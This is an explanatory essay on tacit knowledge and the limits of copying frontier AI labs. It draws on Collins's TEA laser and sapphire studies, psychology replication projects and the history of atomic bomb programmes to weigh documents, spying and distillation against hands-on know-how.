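# Tacit knowledge and the limits of copying frontier AI engineering

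## What is tacit knowledge, and what would it mean to copy a frontier AI lab?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. People acquire it mainly through practice and by spending time with others who already have it. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, has been set down in text, symbols, diagrams or code, so a stranger can learn it by reading. Philosophers and sociologists of science use this distinction to explain why some skills are much easier to pass on than others.

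The distinction now matters commercially in artificial intelligence. A few companies, the frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of ability. Other developers, the followers, try to match them by reading papers, downloading models, hiring staff and sometimes stealing. How much of a leading lab's know-how (its whole practical ability to do the job, written and unwritten) they gain this way depends on what kind of knowledge it is.

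### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His leading example was the cyclist, who can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a mistaken one, of how cyclists keep their balance. People can also recognise faces they cannot fully describe. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a slide file of 550 facial features, but a likeness was only one clue among others. Even photographs were not always enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only from a film of him walking about.

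Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Someone exercising a skill attends to the whole performance and relies on the parts without focusing on them. A batsman who looks at the bat, for example, misses the ball. Careful study can identify some of the parts, but a learner who has mastered each one still has to work out how to combine them. The teacher cannot put this step into words, so pupils have to discover it through their own effort. Polanyi went as far as claiming that all understanding is tacit. When thinking about copying a lab, it is enough to accept the weaker claim that instructions work only for a reader who already knows a good deal.

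Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether Polanyi's better-known slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", means that we cannot tell everything at any one time or that we can never tell some of it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, writing about nuclear weapons in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, chose definitions that cover both meanings. They define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means" such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has formulated completely, and perhaps nobody can, so impersonal means alone cannot transfer it.

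Once enough people hold copies of explicit knowledge, it survives almost anything short of social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge can die with its last practitioners. Modern archaeologists who wanted to knap flint as Stone Age people did had to work out the skill afresh, and they cannot be sure that they recovered the old skill rather than inventing a new one. A lab trying to copy a rival whose offices it cannot visit is in much the same position. Carrigan (2007) writes in *Learning to build the bomb* that people can get tacit knowledge only through their own experience and practice or from a teacher who already has it.

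### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no laboratory he studied could build a certain laser from written sources alone. He later came to think that "tacit" covered several different obstacles, which *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) sorts into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but has not. For example, a cook writes out a cake recipe for a friend but leaves out that the oven runs hot, because it never occurs to the cook that the friend needs to be told. The friend could find out by asking, but does not know to ask. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls such cases "mismatched saliences" and stresses that there is no deep reason why the knowledge goes unstated.

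Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example, though "cannot tell" needs qualifying here because Polanyi did write down a formula for it. To correct an angle of imbalance α at speed v, the rider should steer a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Nobody can ride by that rule because human reactions are too slow, but Collins thinks a robot might. So somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, even if people can't use the explicit version.

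Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people gain it only by living there. Speaking a language as its speakers do requires it. So does riding a bicycle through traffic, because the rider has to sense what other road users expect and how willing they are to give way, and those expectations vary from town to town. Collins does not see how anyone could write this knowledge down, at least by incremental steps from what we know now, though he allows that some genius may yet manage it.

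Collins grades relational, somatic and collective knowledge as weak, medium and strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit. In practice the three are nearly always mixed. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, for example, but in his analysis, judging how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable depends on collective knowledge.

Thornton objects that this scheme has shifted from describing what people know to describing tasks. If a robot could cycle by formula, Collins would count the human cyclist's knowledge as a little less tacit, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. The objection seems right about knowledge, but it matters less for copying, because a copier mostly wants to know whether the task can be written down or built into a machine, regardless of what the original expert knows.

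Training an AI model requires little manual skill, so somatic knowledge probably matters least there. Any company that works fast and documents late must have plenty of relational knowledge. The importance of collective knowledge is harder to assess. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, argue that it matters most in novel research, where results conflict and scientists can only choose between them by judging how competent the experimenters are. Frontier AI development is roughly that sort of research, and many of its results are ambiguous.

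### Secrets are something else

Suppose a lab knows exactly what share of its training data was computer code but chooses not to publish the figure. The figure is a secret. Anyone in the lab could write it down, and a competent rival who read it could use it as well as the lab can.

Collins has classified secrets in two ways. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they visit each other's laboratories. He considered one of them, "concealed knowledge", philosophically dull because it results from deliberate hiding or from journals lacking the space for details. A decade later he classified secrets as relational tacit knowledge, because an outsider has to get them the same way as other knowledge of that kind, by dealing with the person who has it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes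 that relational knowledge is tacit only relative to particular circumstances and relationships. He thinks it deserves more attention than Collins gives it because it shows how ambiguous the border of tacit knowledge is.

The older distinction between secrets and tacit knowledge is more useful for thinking about copying, because the two leak in different ways. A secret can leave in a single file or sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a workshop where AI and security experts pointed out that some of the field's most valuable ideas are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An eavesdropper couldn't pick up tacit knowledge this way, but a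 visitor who stayed for a month might well absorb it.

Knowledge can be tacit without anyone deciding to protect it. Collins's 2000 list includes "unrecognised knowledge", in which an experimenter does something a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Stradivari's apprentices learned to use a particular varnish centuries before anyone understood its importance. A lab that does not know it has such knowledge cannot mark it as confidential, sell it or publish it.

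### How a lab makes a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Development falls into stages, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers overlap and repeat them in practice.

Building a model starts with data. Developers gather text, code and other material from across the internet, then clean it, filter out harmful or worthless items, remove duplicates and convert the rest to a standard format. The contents list of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. It has separate headings for web pages, code, and scientific material and PDFs, and another for deduplication and "decontamination", which means removing from the training data any questions that will later be used to test the model.

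Next, engineers run small tests. They train many little models, change one ingredient at a time, and use the results to predict what will happen at a far larger size. Outsiders tend to underestimate the cost of these experiments. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, they take up most of what AI labs spend on computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled many people by reporting that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but in the same document DeepSeek excluded the earlier research and test runs from that total. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek spent around $1.6 billion on servers.

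The lab then commits to the large training run, known as pretraining. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips feed the data through the model, which learns to predict the next fragment of text. Many developers afterwards train the model for a shorter period on selected material. Reflection AI's stages, for example, include competitive programming and software engineering.

Later training turns a text predictor into something useful. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to success. People's ratings of its answers can also determine what gets strengthened. Reflection AI lists software engineering, mathematics, web search and professional office work among the tasks, and somebody had to select and check each task.

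Throughout this process, staff test the model for ability and for dangerous behaviour, and a bad result may send them back several stages. All of this work depends on the chips, the network between them, and the software that splits one model across thousands of machines and recovers when some of them fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a purpose-built training pipeline can need tens of thousands of lines of code.

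### Four things a follower might copy

"Copying" a lab may mean obtaining a model's weights, reproducing its behaviour, learning the recipe that produced it, or gaining the ability to make the next one. A follower can do some of these without the others, and each requires a different mix of explicit and tacit knowledge.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, adapt it and earn money from it without doing any research. Some developers publish their weights, and someone who stole a closed lab's weights could use them in the same way. Studying the weights may also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. But the thief would have only one model, as it was on the day of the theft, and it would immediately start to become outdated.

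A follower can copy a stronger model's behaviour without breaking in anywhere, by putting questions to the model, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student". How much of the skill transfers depends on the student. In figures that Epoch AI collected, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, while a student with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation alone can produce broad reasoning ability, since that usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the follower must build its own practice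 tasks and systems.

The recipe is the account of how the lab made the model, including the mixture of data, the settings, the order of the stages and the code. It is worth more than any one model because it applies to many. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival that had obtained the method of training on human feedback before its inventors published it. That rival would have gained no finished model, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterward. They add that a recipe typically exists in code, internal documents and its developers' heads at once. Much of it is merely secret, but some of it is tacit, and a thief who takes the documents will not know how much is missing until something fails.

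That leaves the ability to make the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that algorithmic insights "represent the capacity to build frontier AI", but only if whoever steals them also has the computing power, data and engineering talent to use them. That condition matters most, because a recipe records decisions that worked for one size of model on one set of machines. The next model will probably be larger, and some methods change in value with size. Epoch AI notes that the transformer's advantage grows as training runs do, so a small experiment can make a good idea look less useful than it is. Somebody has to decide which experiments to run, which odd results to ignore and when to abandon a run. The recipe contains only the results of such decisions, so it doesn't show how to make them.

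Followers may not need to copy this ability, though, because they may be able to develop it themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI launching its first, o1. Epoch AI suggests that such cases may show a "four minute mile" effect, in which the news that something is possible greatly helps others achieve it. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their advances rested only on theft.

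Computing power also makes the role of tacit knowledge harder to judge. Collins cautions at the start of his 2000 paper that a scientist who cannot repeat an experiment may lack either tacit knowledge or the right equipment. AI labs differ greatly in computing power. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Missing know-how is therefore only one possible explanation for why such companies trail, and Epoch AI thinks computing power is the bigger one.

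The ability to make the next model matters because it determines how long a lab's private gains stay private. A lab can keep its best model for its own staff or a few chosen customers, which leaves followers with nothing to distil, and use it for its own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the resulting speed-up perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that the speed-up could widen the leaders' advantage even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. An unreleased model might, for example, help its makers find a cheaper way to train. If the discovery fits in a memo, the advantage lasts until the memo leaks or someone else has the same idea. If the discovery lies in how a few hundred people have learned to work with that model, a rival with every memo would still have to do most of the learning itself.

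## Why could laboratories not build a laser from published papers?

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British scientists learned to build a laser that none of the laboratories Collins studied could build from written sources alone. The laser was a good test of whether a rival with every document could do without the people who wrote them, because several teams were trying to copy it at once and it plainly either worked or did not.

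### A laser that most laboratories could afford

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. But above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, an electric current tends to jump through a gas in a single arc, like lightning, instead of spreading evenly as the laser requires. The TEA laser sends the current across the beam's path, which keeps the voltage manageable, and in pulses too short for an arc to form.

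A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first ran such a laser in early 1968 and kept the work secret for two years. A journal rejected Origin's first article as not particularly interesting. Most British scientists learned of the laser in January 1970 from a short note in *New Scientist* about a "plywood laser", one version of which had a plywood box as its cavity. A fuller article appeared in a physics journal that June.

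Someone who had built the simplest version of the laser before could build another in a few days. A later design, the double discharge laser, might take several weeks because some parts were hard to machine. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already own. Money was therefore not much of an obstacle, which makes the laser a cleaner test of the importance of tacit knowledge than AI.

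In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five to universities. He found them by asking each one for the names of others, then interviewed the scientists at length and toured their laboratories. Later he did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He could easily tell who had succeeded because, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

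Several teams tried to build a laser from published articles, unpublished drafts and internal reports, and all of them failed. The teams that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. In a conversation published as *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins remembered this as "a very clean result" in which the people whose lasers failed were those who had not spent time with people whose lasers worked. In his original paper, though, attempts that followed a visit often failed too, and the builders went back for more visits and calls.

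### What the papers and the hosts left out

Some gaps in the papers were deliberate. The early articles were meant to establish priority, and some scientists thought they would have misled a builder more than they helped. A member of Origin told Collins that there is "always enough to show that you've done it" in an article, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

Other gaps existed because the inventors did not understand their own device. They found the double discharge design by accident, when wires they had added to an earlier model for one reason improved it for another. One scientist had four conflicting theories of how these lasers worked. On a visit to another laboratory, a member of Origin saw that its laser's success depended on the transformer's inductance, which people then considered quite insignificant. He saw this only because of his previous experience. Inductance opposes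 changes in a circuit's current, so a laser that relies on very short pulses cannot tolerate much of it.

Collins gave *Physics Today* a similar example. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor (a device that stores charge), and anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. That lead was so long that its inductance kept the laser from firing. People who had visited a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams show which parts connect, not how far apart they should be.

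The source laboratory also gave the impression that the electrodes of one double discharge model had to be machined more accurately than necessary. The electrodes had curved surfaces called Rogowski profiles, and the laboratory supplied the equations for the curve. One British laboratory found them impossible to make. Another had roughed out the shape with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of their lasers worked well. Collins estimated that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, the price of a complete laser, by talking to its neighbours. Someone who stole all of the source laboratory's files would therefore still have been misled about the electrodes.

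Hosts could withhold information without refusing to answer a question. Nearly every laboratory told Collins that anyone was welcome to look around, and nobody reported being turned away. But some hosts showed only part of the apparatus, and others answered whatever the visitor asked and volunteered nothing. This works because a visitor does not know which questions matter. People admitted holding back only when Collins probed them on technical details. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth."

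### How the skill travelled

Collins mapped the twelve links through which the laboratories had passed on the skill. In four, people moved for long periods as visiting fellows, students on placement or temporary staff, and the rest ran through visits and calls. Most grew out of an older relationship. In six cases the two sides already exchanged information on other matters, and in one North American case a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source. Only one link began with a simple letter, and it was fragile until the laboratory started sending students.

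In Britain, nearly all the know-how passed through one government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. The other six laboratories had little contact with each other. Of the fifteen possible pairs among them, eight had not heard of each other's TEA laser work, and when Collins's interviews supplied the missing names, nobody got in touch. The universities saw themselves as competitors, and small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to help others without worrying about competition, though it became harder to reach as enquiries increased. Teaching others also took up the inventors' time. One calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that requests for lectures and conference talks had stopped his development work for a full year.

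Every laboratory that taught the skill had a working laser. Twice, scientists told Collins that they had tried to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. This is strong evidence for tacit knowledge, because such a person could pass on everything explicit. Even the two Canadian firms that bought the rights to manufacture the laser received continuing advice from the inventors as well as engineers' drawings. A laboratory could avoid the problem by buying a finished laser from these firms, but by the time Collins wrote, only one British laboratory had done so, after failing to build its own.

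### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins later found a skill that took far longer to pass on. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how long it rings after someone strikes it. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, and the vibrations take τ seconds to shrink to about 37% of their starting size, then Q = πfτ. From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. At that Q, the vibrations of a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second take almost an hour to shrink to 37%. Nobody outside Moscow could get a Q beyond about 5 × 10⁷, at which the same crystal's vibrations take less than seven minutes to shrink that far. The mirrors of planned gravitational-wave detectors needed a material with a very high Q, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to match the Russian figure. None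 succeeded until the summer of 1999.

Doubt explains part of the delay. During the Cold War, Western physicists had few ties with their Russian colleagues and found it hard to judge the standing of Russian research groups. They also wondered whether the secret lay in the crystals. Collins reports that the Russians did nothing to clear this up, which let others suppose they had special sapphire developed for the military. Still, the claim was plausible. It broke no physical law, and errors in this experiment nearly always make Q look too low, because energy can leak out of a crystal in many ways but can hardly get in by accident.

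In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have one. The Glasgow team worked on it for three weeks, tried 20 ways of hanging it, and measured no more than about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this particular piece was not as good as he had said. Collins observes that in a field like telepathy research, that exchange would have nearly discredited the claim. But the Glasgow team had seen Checkhov correctly predict when a change would make things worse, and they went on believing him. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after a 90-hour week in the laboratory the group measured a Q above 10⁸. A Glasgow physicist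 who had been there then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins calls trust an essential prerequisite for passing on the skill. The order of events supports this, since the Glasgow team trusted the result for about a year before they could reproduce it. Without that trust, they would have had good reason to stop trying.

Much of what they learned was how long to persist. Before, if a morning's runs kept giving the same Q, they were tempted to accept it. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny adjustments, before he believed a figure. He also shortened each run. Glasgow had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every measurement, and he halved the pumping time by accepting a poorer vacuum for all but the final runs. He hung the crystals on much shorter threads, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with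 the crystal and drain its energy. He also replaced steel piano wire with fine silk, which he greased with lard or by rubbing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, had already mentioned a fatty film "(e.g., pork fat)" where the thread touches the crystal, and it included a drawing of a very short suspension. A reader could easily have taken the drawing as a simplified sketch. The book did not indicate how much these details mattered or exactly how much grease to use. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by the faint band that the thread left on the crystal.

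To help future copiers, Collins proposed that papers should report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example of a few lines, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about seven runs, with a range from one to 13. Authors rarely include such figures because, as he admits, they would look like a confession of weakness. But a copier could use them to judge whether 50 failures in a row are normal or a sign that the method is wrong.

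### How much of the difficulty was tacit?

These studies did not set out to separate tacit knowledge from secrecy. Collins told Fetz that he had never heard the term "tacit knowledge" when he wrote the laser paper, and added it at a referee's suggestion. His own idea was that learning to build the laser was like learning a language. His account of the published papers has also changed. In 1974 he wrote that they seemed to have had "no significant information content". In 2021 he told *Physics Today* that the journals had contained very good information, and he blamed the failures on details such as the capacitor lead. The difference matters because, if the authors held things back, the failures are partly evidence of secrecy. The 1974 account deserves more weight because it rests on interviews from the time.

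Rivalry and withholding therefore explain only some of the trouble. Laboratories could not hide the importance of the transformer when they did not know of it themselves. As far as anyone can tell, the source laboratory gained nothing by exaggerating the accuracy of its electrodes. The would-be teachers who had all the particulars had nothing left to conceal. These cases are few, however, and Collins did not try to measure how much of the delay each cause produced.

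Collins's sample also has a weakness. Asking scientists to name other builders tends to miss anyone who worked alone from the literature, and such a person would have refuted him. Collins knew this and ran three checks: a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a search of research grant applications, and a search for papers that cited the original work. The checks turned up no new names, but they found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven laboratories he already knew about. If the checks were independent and a loner was as easy to find as the others, there was about a one-in-five chance that all three would miss him (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21). The finding probably stands, but it is less secure than it sounds in Collins's later interviews.

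More detailed documents might also have changed the result. While Collins was finishing his paper, a journal published an unusually complete guide to building a double discharge laser, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory decided to follow it. The laboratory first phoned the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were right, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins's paper went to press before anyone knew whether the laser worked.

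Some laboratories also succeeded without contact. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built double discharge lasers no more than six months after Origin. In July 1999, within weeks of the Glasgow success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian sapphire figures, using tungsten wire. A capable team could catch up without copying, as with the reasoning models that followed o1. Collins warned that the field he picked probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and experimental and its scientists had learned little of the necessary craft during their training.

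Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) raised the doubts more generally. Its subheading describes the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact as "moot", but the text is much less dismissive. It retells the sapphire story as a case where written methods were not enough, although it makes the experimenter's own skin grease the missing ingredient, whereas in Collins's account lard worked as well. Its argument for change comes from two British researchers, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who held that tacit knowledge in biology was spreading and becoming explicit as communication improved. It also mentions a journal that requires scientists to film their techniques. Video would have shown a viewer the short thread and the capacitor frame, but it would have helped less with the transformer, because nobody would have known to film it. The editorial offers no case in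 which a team learned a difficult new technique entirely at a distance, so it is better evidence that the barrier can fall over time than that it never existed.

### Following the protocol in psychology

Psychologists have since tried hard to write everything down. After many well-known findings failed to replicate in the early 2010s, reformers in the field pressed researchers to publish their materials, data and analysis code. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) studied 16 later replication projects paid for by Dutch research funders. They interviewed the leaders of all 16 and about 20 other team members, and observed six of the experiments in progress.

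Many of the replicators expected to follow a recipe, and one thought the only real work would be moving the tasks to a newer version of the software. But the instructions turned out to be vague, and many had to ask the original authors for details. One researcher thought the paper she was repeating was well reported, yet she said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to the authors. She explained that it is very hard to write down every detail. Her case is relevant to AI because analysing data requires no delicate apparatus or manual skill.

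The replicators wrote much fuller protocols with the same aim but still had trouble. A laboratory manager who worked on several large joint replications told Brenninkmeijer and colleagues that he still had to contact the people who wrote today's protocols, and that for one study he had gone through the whole document with them on a video call. Another replicator photographed the materials because they could not be described adequately in words, then wondered who would have the patience to read all the documentation.

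An email or a call closed most of these gaps, which suggests that the missing knowledge was relational. Others took practice to close. One assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress, which she did by copying her supervisor and rehearsing. Her supervisor also liked trainees to take part in the experiment themselves, so that they would know how it felt. A colleague teaching someone to use an eye tracker could only advise practising on a roommate, staying calm and getting a feeling for it.

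The psychologists also had no test as decisive as a smoking wall. Many agreed in writing beforehand on what would count as success. One team, repeating a study that had reported a rate of 98%, argued over whether 75% or 50% would be enough and settled on 75%. Even so, members of another project later disagreed about whether they had reproduced the original result, because it met the agreed criteria in most of their laboratories but not all. Without a clear test of success, it can be hard to know whether any know-how is missing.

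## How much did plans and spies help others copy the atomic bomb?

The psychologists could argue about whether a replication had worked, but a test explosion leaves bomb builders little room for argument. The atomic bomb is also the case where documents were most likely to be enough, because governments would spend almost anything to get it and several had detailed plans from spies, allies or former colleagues.

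MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) is the fullest comparison of these programmes. "Uninvention" here means the world losing the ability to build the bomb. The two sociologists used published histories and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

### From 43 people to 3,000

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in New Mexico in 1943, physicists already knew in outline how an atomic bomb would work. The theorist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. Some thought little remained to be done. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because once the nuclear material existed it would be "easy and obvious" to put a bomb together.

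The laboratory's founders were nearly as confident. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned for six theorists, 12 experimentalists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, 43 people in all. Oppenheimer enlarged the plans only slightly. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

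Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium, one of the two nuclear materials, at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that produced it, but much came from jobs that had looked simple. The physicists had expected to buy one major component from the military. Nothing the military made was suitable, so they designed and tested most of it themselves, with help from the navy's senior designer. In 1944, they found that plutonium from the reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied earlier. They had to abandon their planned plutonium design, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

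Los Alamos got some of the skills it needed from unexpected people. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. When its theorists moved into a branch of physics that they knew less well, their work was "too formal and mathematical" until Geoffrey Taylor, a British physicist with long experience in that branch, supplied the intuition they lacked. A group of women, mostly scientists' wives, did calculations on hand-operated machines, with one adding, another multiplying and another cubing. The laboratory had begun much like a large university physics department, but it became an organisation in which managers assigned each newcomer a narrow task.

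Knowing the physics was not enough, but not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. Once someone had discovered how reactor plutonium behaved, for example, a spy could have passed that on in a sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the physicists might only have needed explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the history suggests otherwise, but add that historians had not been investigating that question. The later programmes are better evidence on it, because their builders could start from what Los Alamos had learned.

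### Copying with the plans in hand

The table compares five attempts, with dates and outcomes from MacKenzie and Spinardi. For comparison, the original American project took about three years.

| Attempt | Documents | People with experience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | Detailed description of the first American bomb | None | First test worked after four years |
| Britain, 1947–1952 | Manual written from memory | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | First test worked after five years, with an altered design |
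| Livermore (US), 1952–1955 | Full access to Los Alamos files | A small minority of staff | First two tests failed; first success in March 1955 |
| Pakistan, from about 1974 | Reportedly a proven Chinese design | None known | Several years to master one main part of the design |
| Iraq, mid-1970s to 1991 | Published research and weapons-related software, plus much bought equipment | Very few | No bomb |

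The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the same American bomb. The Soviets worked from papers that Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission to Los Alamos, had passed to their intelligence service. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received these papers in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but thought it safer to copy. Officials asked why Khariton needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his side "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. Engineering caused the most trouble because the scientists knew little about large-scale production. In 1948 General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, became Khariton's deputy in charge of engineering.

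Besides plans, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, spread across the laboratory's divisions. But in 1946 an American law ended the collaboration, and the British had left their written records behind under their agreement with the Americans. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. Fuchs was the most useful contributor, because he remembered a great deal from his spying and had also taken papers with him.

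The British veterans could clearly list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they knew much less about how to make some of the parts because none of them had done those jobs. In November 1944, planners expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone. The British also moved further from the American design. They thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb, as the Americans had done with the Nagasaki bomb, so they changed the design in 1950. They changed it again in 1951.

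Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union despite its experienced people, but the two programmes had very different resources. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. The British programme had to compete with other parts of its own government for skilled staff. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how much time the veterans saved.

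The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 but broke its promise. It did supply a reactor and train thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but Chinese colleagues remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to China as "mute monks who would read but not speak." When the Soviet experts left in 1960, the two weapons designers among them left behind shredded papers that were still legible. China tested its first bomb in 1964, after about nine years of work involving several hundred thousand people.

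Staff with the right clearances at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, in California, could see all of Los Alamos's diagrams and data. But Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Teller, who had founded Livermore, and this made it harder for the two groups to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed, and one left the tower that had held the device standing. A Livermore hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy.

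Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures are only weak evidence about whether files are enough to repeat an existing design, and better evidence about whether they are enough to create a new one. A company that obtained a frontier lab's complete recipe would be in Livermore's position as soon as it tried something the recipe did not cover.

### What the spying saved

Estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union differ by a year or two. In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Gordon Dean, put it at one to two years, according to a newspaper report headlined *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Dean also said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs knew all about it. The historian David Holloway cites estimates that the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without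 spying. They tested one in August 1949, so on that view the spies saved them roughly two to three years.

After the Cold War, some Soviet intelligence veterans may have claimed too much of the credit for the first Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version* (1993), rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists had produced it. Khariton and the intelligence officers each had an interest in their own account, but both can be largely true. The spies' papers could save the team a couple of years and still leave it with nearly all the experiments to do.

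Much of the value of plans and spies lay in showing which routes were worth taking. Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let Soviet scientists bypass many laborious stages. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they did not know which would work. Fuchs's material, together with a general history of the project that the US government published in 1945, gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer. This knowledge is explicit and brief, but it can save a follower a great deal of money.

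But intelligence is of no use to people who do not believe it. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Kurchatov believed them but could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he presented them in meetings and seminars as promising suggestions. Unlike the Glasgow physicists, who had seen their Moscow colleague at work, Soviet leaders had little reason to trust Fuchs's papers until the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

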